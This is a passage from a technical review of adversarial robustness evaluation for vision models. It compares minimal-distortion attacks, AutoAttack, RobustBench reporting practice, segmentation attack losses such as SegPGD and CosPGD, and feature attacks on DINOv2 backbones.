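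Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size does not determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Auto-PGD and FMN illustrate why both choices make sense, but the benchmark did not test them separately, and the attacks differ in many other ways.

The ranking also depends on the limit of 2,000 queries and on default settings. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack with up to 400,000 queries per image, and Cinà and colleagues had to drastically shorten its search for the penalty weight to fit it into the benchmark. The attack's low rank shows that it is a poor choice when queries are limited, but the order might be different with 200 times as many queries.

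### One attack, two very different scores

Auto-PGD's original code scored 36.2% on ImageNet in ℓ2, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%. In ℓ∞, the scores were 39.1% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code uses cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses DLR loss.

The difference in loss may explain the gap, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the two versions also differ in other ways, such as whether each image can have its own ε. There are reasons to doubt that the loss explains all of it. The two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the average over four models fell by almost 60 points. Since no model can lose more than 100, at least three of the four must have contributed, and at least two of those three were trained against attacks. Yet when Xie and colleagues compared losses on eleven ImageNet models trained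 that way, cross-entropy did better than DLR on eight.

Running each version with each loss would answer the question and take only two more runs per model. For now, the result shows that the name "Auto-PGD" does not identify an attack precisely enough to reproduce a measurement.

### Combining attacks under a query limit

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so different attacks must have found the closest example on different images. In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the best combination of minimal-distortion attacks within a given number of queries.

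They started with seven solvers, all able to target particular wrong classes and five able to restart from random points. On 17 models, they recorded how the distances shrank as each attack used more queries. A greedy procedure then built the combination by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack would raise the average optimality most per additional query, until the total reached the limit or no addition helped. For ℓ∞ and a limit of 4,000 queries, it assigned 800 to FMN, 800 to APGD_min with cross-entropy and 2,400 to APGD_min with DLR, including restarts. The combinations for 8,000 and 12,000 queries extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 and continue the same run later.

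The researchers compared these combinations with AutoAttack on 13 other models, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows the number of models on which each combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole robustness curve and then at the single budget evaluators usually report. For CIFAR-10 these budgets are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Distance | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget, 4,000 queries | Usual budget, 12,000 queries |
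|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The combination's advantage in ℓ2 is convincing. With 4,000 queries, it matched or beat AutoAttack on every model at the usual budget, although AutoAttack used between 5,800 and 7,100 queries per image on seven of them. With 12,000 queries, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did.

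In ℓ∞, the distance that most published results use, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the usual budget. Its robust accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average than those of the 12,000-query combination, using at most 6,700 queries. Some of these differences were a single image in 1,000. In ℓ1, AutoAttack used fewer than 3,700 queries on every model and still beat the 4,000-query combination on 11 of the 13 models.

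An evaluator who wants robust accuracy at one budget in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ therefore has little reason to replace AutoAttack. The combination is more attractive for a whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because it returns a distance for each image, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for every budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and interpolated linearly between the results. The interpolation introduces some error into AutoAttack's scores, which matters when the scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

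The scoring may slightly favour the combinations. The pool that defines the best known distances includes the solvers used to build the combinations, but not AutoAttack. If only AutoAttack finds a very close adversarial example, the best known distance stays the same and the combination's score does not drop for missing it. Nine of the 13 test models also come from the same papers or code library as one of the 17 models used to build the combinations, so the test set is not fully independent.

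Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to the pool of attacks, and that the query limit does not include the large amount of computation needed to build the combinations. They also warn that a pool of gradient attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Anyone who uses the new combinations on an unfamiliar defence should therefore add a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.

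### How the ranking of models changes with ε

The same study shows that the curves of real models can cross, as those of Model 1 and Model 2 do. When the researchers ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models ranked at different ℓ∞ budgets moved by at least two places.

These figures cover a wide range of budgets, and not every change in rank would matter to a user. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget. Most ℓ∞ rank changes therefore seem to happen at smaller budgets, where a model's ordinary accuracy still strongly affects its rank.

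They propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing ε. For each image, they take the largest minimal distortion that any compared model achieved. These distances define an imaginary best model, and a real model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. For Models 1 and 2, the imaginary model's distances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 0.74. Model 1 scores 0.50/0.74 = 68% and Model 2 scores 0.66/0.74 = 89%.

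The index ranks models in the same order as their average distance because the denominator is the same for every model. It avoids choosing a single ε by weighting all budgets equally, but that weighting is also a choice, and it lets large distances on a few images raise a model's rank. Model 2 ranks first even though a change of 0.2 is enough to make it misclassify two of its five images. The average also includes budgets so large that the correct label may have changed.

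The index and accuracy at a fixed budget can rank models differently. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, ranked third at ε = 8/255, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.5%, compared with 67.8% for two other models. It must have made up the difference at other budgets. For these models, the choice of distance changes the ranking more than the choice of ε does. The same model ranked 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2.

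Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. Because more queries can only lower a measured curve, the evaluator can stop and reject the new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established model's curve after 12,000. This shortcut correctly predicts the result of the full test, but it can't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's.

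### The case for one budget and the case for the curve

A single perturbation budget is the right choice when it comes from a stated threat, and testing it on a fragile model takes little computation. In the comparison on 13 models, AutoAttack needed as few as 192 queries per image.

It also makes results from different laboratories comparable, which is the purpose of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10. It excludes defences that have generally zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these tend to obstruct gradient attacks without being more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and is intended to report the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

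In February 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% without an attack. The model dates from 2024, and the project had not updated its code for almost a year. In late 2020, the top robust accuracy in the ranking on RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, was 65.87%, and a model by Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%. This progress is visible because the ranking uses a common perturbation budget, and papers that each chose their own ε could not have shown it.

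The list's order depends on the budget. In 2026, the sixth-ranked model had an accuracy of 95.19% without an attack (ε = 0) and 69.71% at 8/255. It was 1.5 points ahead of the leader at ε = 0 and 4 points behind at 8/255, so the two models' accuracy curves must cross between those budgets. Liang and colleagues suggest that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness may arise partly because different models are most robust at different budgets. They also searched the literature for a rigorous justification of the usual budgets and found none.

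A badly chosen budget can make robust accuracy uninformative. Liang and colleagues used their solver PWCF to estimate minimal distortions in LPIPS for 85 ImageNet photographs, on a model trained to resist LPIPS attacks. All 85 distortions were well below 0.5, the budget that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. At that budget, PWCF successfully attacked every image in the validation set, so the robust accuracy was 0%. A second model with half the minimal distortions would also have scored 0%, although the distortions would have shown the difference between the two models.

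The curve is worth measuring even when only one budget matters, because it also helps expose a faulty attack. An evaluator who has only a budget-constrained attack can build a rough curve from runs at five or six budgets. An image that breaks at 4/255 should count as broken at 8/255 too, even if the run at 8/255 fails. It is usually best to publish the curve and mark the budget that matters on it. If a table has room for only one more number, the median distance is a better choice than the area because it is easier to interpret and less sensitive to a few extreme images.

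### What a report should state

Evaluations often give too little attention to the number of images. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images and obtain a robust accuracy of 52%. The full AutoAttack gives the same model 59.53% on the whole test set. The weaker test gave the lower figure because of its small sample. The standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 images, about 1.5 with 1,000 and about 0.5 with 10,000. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only for the images that the evaluator attacked.

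A reader who wants to check or reuse a result needs the following:

- **Images:** how many, how the evaluator selected them, the accuracy without an attack, and whether images that the model already gets wrong count as broken.
- **Distance and budget:** the norm or other distance, the pixel scale, the image size, and the reason for the chosen ε.
- **Attack:** the library and version, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, the target classes, and the average number of queries per image.
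- **Results:** the robustness curve, the robust accuracy at the chosen ε, and the number of images on which a minimal-distortion attack found nothing.
- **Checks:** the result with an unlimited budget, the result of a gradient-free attack, and any changes the evaluator made to adapt the attack to the defence.

For the model in that tutorial, the main result could be stated as follows: "The model correctly classifies 89.69% of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy on the same images is at most 59.53% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, measured with the standard version of AutoAttack." The evaluator should also publish the distance found for each image, so that anyone with a stronger attack can replace individual values and redraw the curve without repeating the whole test.

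## Adapting the loss to another task head

A backbone such as DINOv2 can feed a classifier, a segmentation head or a depth estimator. An attacker who switches heads can keep the same distance metric, pixel limits and projections, because these involve only the image. Backpropagation computes the gradient through the new head and the backbone, but the attacker has to supply a new loss and decide what counts as success.

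### Semantic segmentation

A segmentation head returns a full set of class logits for every pixel, so the model makes one classification per pixel. Evaluators usually report the share of pixels it gets right and the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For class s, with TP correctly labelled pixels, FP pixels wrongly given that label and FN pixels of that class given another,

IoU_s = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

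and mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose a test set has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. An attack that turns every pedestrian pixel into road leaves 90% accuracy but an mIoU of only 45%. If it turns 10 road pixels into pedestrian instead, accuracy is again 90%, but mIoU is 69%.

The obvious loss for attacking a segmentation model, the sum of the cross-entropies of all pixels, works poorly because it gives more weight to pixels that are already misclassified. For a pixel with two possible classes and true-class probability p, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the margin has size 1 − p. A correctly labelled pixel with margin 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.27, while a misclassified one with margin −4 gets 0.98. If lowering one margin raises the other, the attack lowers the margin of the misclassified pixel and makes the correct one harder to flip. This problem doesn't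 arise with an image classifier, which has only one label to change, so the attack has succeeded once that label is wrong.

Running the attack for more steps partly compensates for this. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to attack a street-scene model that they had trained to resist attacks. Ordinary PGD lowered its mIoU from 71.3% to 28.8% in 10 steps, 9.3% in 40 and 4.0% in 100.

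### Giving the pixels different weights

SegPGD splits the sum into correctly and wrongly labelled pixels and weights them differently:

(1 − λ) Σ_correct CE + λ Σ_wrong CE, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T at step t of T

At the first step, only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss, but by the end misclassified pixels count almost equally. Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at zero throughout does not work well, because pixels that the attack has already flipped can flip back once they no longer count toward the loss.

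*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the two groups with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the pixel's predicted probabilities and its true label, which equals p_y / ‖p‖₂. This weight approaches 1 for a confident correct prediction and 0 for a confident wrong one.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, propose three losses. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities p and the true label, written as a vector e_y with a 1 for the true class:

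JS = ½ KL(p ‖ q) + ½ KL(e_y ‖ q), with q = (p + e_y) / 2

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, JS has an upper limit, and its gradient vanishes as p_y approaches zero. The masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that are already misclassified. The balanced version also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class.

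The next table applies the formulas to a model with four output pixels and two classes. It gives each pixel's share of the total weight on the margin gradients, with CosPGD's cosine treated as a fixed weight.

| Loss | Margin 4 | Margin 1 | Margin −1 | Margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 13% | 37% | 49% |
| SegPGD, first step | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 2% | 31% | 28% | 38% |
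| CosPGD | 3% | 47% | 47% | 3% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2% | 30% | 55% | 13% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

CosPGD and Jensen–Shannon concentrate on pixels near the boundary, including those that have just crossed it and could easily cross back. However, if a CosPGD attack differentiates the whole product of cosine and cross-entropy, it pushes clearly wrong pixels back towards the correct label. This is because, in a two-class pixel, the product peaks when the true-class probability is slightly above 0.4 and falls towards zero as that probability drops further.

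The balanced loss targets mIoU. An attacker cannot optimise mIoU one image at a time, because evaluators compute it from pixel counts over the whole test set. But leaving FP out of the denominator can only raise the ratio, so

IoU_s ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

and the right-hand side is the accuracy on class s. Average class accuracy is thus an upper bound on mIoU, and it splits into a separate contribution from each image. In the road example, a pedestrian pixel counts nine times as much as a road pixel.

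### Disagreement over which attack is strongest

Agnihotri and colleagues tested an ordinary segmentation model on PascalVOC with a budget of about 8/255. After up to 100 steps, PGD left an mIoU of 6.79%, SegPGD 2.69% and CosPGD almost zero. Croce and colleagues instead found that SegPGD left lower pixel accuracy than CosPGD in all 18 combinations of model and budget they tried. They had to write both attacks themselves, used different models and chose the step sizes with a small search. Any of these may explain the disagreement, which is a reason to run both attacks.

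Their own losses did better than either, especially at large budgets. These are the results for a PascalVOC model that they trained to resist attacks, given as pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in percent. Without an attack, the figures are 92.7 and 75.9.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0, 65.6 | 77.8, 47.3 | 56.6, 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7, 64.8 | 74.2, 41.4 | 45.3, 15.8 |
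| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7, 64.9 | 73.9, 41.3 | 38.6, 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2, 65.9 | 74.0, 40.6 | 31.5, 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4, 67.4 | 77.4, 38.4 | 36.9, 6.7 |
| Last three combined (SEA) | 88.6, 64.9 | 71.7, 34.6 | 28.1, 5.5 |

Masking works best at the largest budget and Jensen–Shannon at the smallest. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far past the boundary that they rarely become correct again, so a mask can safely ignore them. With a small budget, most misclassified pixels stay close to the boundary, and the loss has to keep them misclassified.

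The table does not isolate the effect of the loss. CosPGD and SegPGD ran with ordinary PGD, while the new losses ran with Auto-PGD and a shrinking budget. The budget was 2ε for 90 iterations, 1.5ε for the next 90 and ε for the last 120. This schedule beat a constant budget in almost every test with the same number of iterations. The combined attack, SEA, also uses 900 iterations per image instead of 300.

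When combining attacks to measure accuracy, the evaluator keeps the most damaging result for each image, but for mIoU the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others. Croce and colleagues start from the attack with the lowest overall mIoU and switch individual images to another attack as long as this lowers it. This greedy search may miss the worst combination, so the reported mIoU is an upper bound on the lowest mIoU that the attacks already run could produce. SEA also has no gradient-free component, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients.

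### Minimal distortion with a million constraints

An image classifier has changed its prediction or it has not, but a segmentation attack can succeed on any share of the pixels. The minimal-distortion problem therefore needs a chosen share ν:

minimise ‖δ‖_∞ such that at least a share ν of the labelled pixels is wrong and x_o + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

If ν were 100%, one pixel that is hard to flip could determine the result. Suppose the distances needed to flip four pixels separately are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Flipping any three takes at least 0.3, while flipping all four takes at least 2.0. Both could take more, because the same change to the image has to flip all the chosen pixels.

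*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) sets ν, the share of pixels that an attack must cause to be misclassified, to 99%. An image from the Cityscapes street-scene collection has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so an attack can leave about 21,000 of them correct and still succeed. Those pixels could form a square of 144 by 144, which could contain a pedestrian. A distance for segmentation is therefore hard to interpret without its ν, and a low distance at 99% does not prove that the attack removed any particular object from the predicted segmentation.

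The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for one penalty weight, which is impractical with two million constraints. Rony and colleagues extend the augmented Lagrangian method of their ALMA attack by giving every pixel its own weight, which adjusts during the run. They add two rules to keep the weights under control:

- **Masking:** the attack ignores the pixels that are hardest to flip. It starts with all of them and gradually reduces the share it pursues to 99%, so the weights of hopeless pixels do not keep growing.
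- **Scaling:** one common factor multiplies all the constraints. It rises while fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong and falls once the attack reaches that share.

After each gradient step on the penalties, the attack takes a proximal step, as PDPGD does. This step weights the ℓ∞ distance by λ and keeps pixels within their valid range. Away from the limits of that range, it clips the largest changes to a common size so that the total amount removed equals λ. With λ = 0.06, the change (0.10, 0.06, 0.01) becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.01). The attack finds the common size with a one-dimensional search of at most 29 iterations.

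For every model tested on Cityscapes, the average ℓ∞ distance was below 1/255. This is smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image file, so saving the image can undo the attack. Computing the gradient also takes a lot of memory, about 22 GiB for one network on a full Cityscapes image.

Croce and colleagues later adapted their own attacks to this problem and reported much better results than the proximal attack, especially on robust models, where the perturbations found by the proximal attack may be far larger than the minimum.

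### Text embeddings, depth and retrieval

In zero-shot classification, the user describes the classes in words instead of training a head. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns the image into a list of numbers v and each class description into a list t_j. The logits are

z_j = s · cos(v, t_j)

with s a fixed scale. The text embeddings thus act as the weights of a linear head on the normalised image features, and every classification loss applies unchanged. The attacker has to know the descriptions, though, because rewording one or adding a class changes the head.

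A depth head estimates the distance to the object at each pixel, so an attacker can maximise the root-mean-square error and must choose how large an error counts as success. For image retrieval, the loss can be the similarity between a query and its correct matches, and success can mean that none of those matches appears in the first k results. SegPGD treats each prediction as either correct or wrong, so it cannot be applied directly to numerical outputs. CosPGD can, and Agnihotri and colleagues also used it on optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel between two video frames.

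### What an attack on one head does to another

Pulfer and colleagues attacked the classification and segmentation heads of one DINOv2 backbone and compared these attacks with one that uses no head, at a PSNR of 40 dB. The attack without a head minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the original and changed images, after subtracting the average features of a set of training images. The solver is PGD with 50 steps.

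DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and returns one list of features per patch (the patch tokens) and one for the whole image (the class token). The feature attack can target either or both. To compare it with an attack through the head, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency as

η = 100 × (performance under the attack − clean performance) / (performance under the head's own attack − clean performance)

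An attack with no effect scores 0%, and one that does as much damage as the attack through the head scores 100%. The table gives results for the smaller of two backbones, with η in brackets:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 (0%) | 81.4 (0%) |
| Through the classification head | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |
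| On the class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| On the patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| On both kinds of token | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks made for one head have limited effect on others, but their figures support this only for the segmentation attack, which leaves the classifier with 40.6% accuracy. The classification attack damages segmentation about as much as the feature attack on the class token does. On the larger backbone, the classification attack's relative efficiency on segmentation is 93%.

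The asymmetry may come from the heads' inputs. In a wider test on 18 backbones, Pulfer and colleagues gave the segmentation head the class token alongside every patch token. If they did the same here, corrupting the class token would affect every pixel. Their example images fit this explanation, since classification attacks often changed a region's label but hardly moved its outline.

The reference for 100% is also only one attack's result. For segmentation, the paper does not state that attack's loss, and elsewhere it lists an mIoU of 11.8 for what appears to be the same test. On the larger backbone, the feature attack on patch tokens lowered mIoU to 7.5, while the attack through the segmentation head lowered it to 8.9, which gives the feature attack a relative efficiency of 102%. An attack that found the most damaging image for the head within the budget would do at least as well as any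 feature attack with the same budget, because the feature attack's image is also within that budget.

A feature attack needs its own settings, such as which layer to disturb. Attacking the class token at the last of the network's 12 layers reduced classification accuracy to 7.5%, while attacking it at the sixth layer left accuracy at 91.1%.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attack a different part of the backbone in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. The attack minimizes the overlap between the last layer's attention weights and their original values, pushes the image's embedding away from the original, or does both. The first row below is for a standard vision transformer at a budget of 2/255, and the other two are for DINOv2 at 8/255. The head attack is PGD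 for classification and a version of PGD adapted to each of the other tasks.

| Task and measure | No attack | Through the head | Attention | Embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success | – | 99.9% | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 42.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Depth, root-mean-square error | 0.49 | 2.60 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

Silva and colleagues suggest that attacks on attention suit tasks that depend on spatial detail, while attacks on the embedding suit tasks that depend on the image as a whole. The segmentation and classification results fit this, but the three depth results are too close to add much support. The depth errors were further apart on a larger backbone, at 1.35 for the attention attack and 1.07 for the embedding attack.

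### What knowing the head is worth

Attacking through the head helps most clearly in depth estimation. By the measure of Pulfer and colleagues, the attention attack has a relative efficiency of 48% on the smaller depth model and 39% on the larger one. On classification and segmentation, the best feature attacks come close to 100%, partly because accuracy and mIoU cannot fall below zero. Neither study used backbones trained to resist attacks, so almost any competent attack brings these metrics close to zero. A smaller perturbation budget, or a comparison of minimal distortions, might show a larger advantage for the head attack.

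Knowing the head also lets the attacker choose which wrong output it produces. An attacker who only pushes the features away from the original can't control which class, outline or depth the head will produce. To make a targeted attack without the head, the attacker would need to know which features lead to the desired output.

A task-specific attack needs a separate loss, success threshold and run for every head, and some heads are much larger than the backbone. PaliGemma, for example, answers questions about images by passing visual features to a language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only its image encoder, without running the language model during the attack. At 40 dB, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with open answers.

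A feature attack bypasses the task head but still requires knowing the backbone. Feature attacks computed on the public DINOv2 model left 0.2% classification accuracy when the backbone was unchanged and 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the original weights. After full fine-tuning, accuracy under the same attack was 92.4%. Attacks through the original head also failed, leaving 92.0%. An evaluator should therefore compute gradients on the fine-tuned model, attack through its head, and also count any successes of a feature attack. If the backbone's task heads do not exist yet, a feature attack is the more practical test, but its failure would not show that those heads will be robust.
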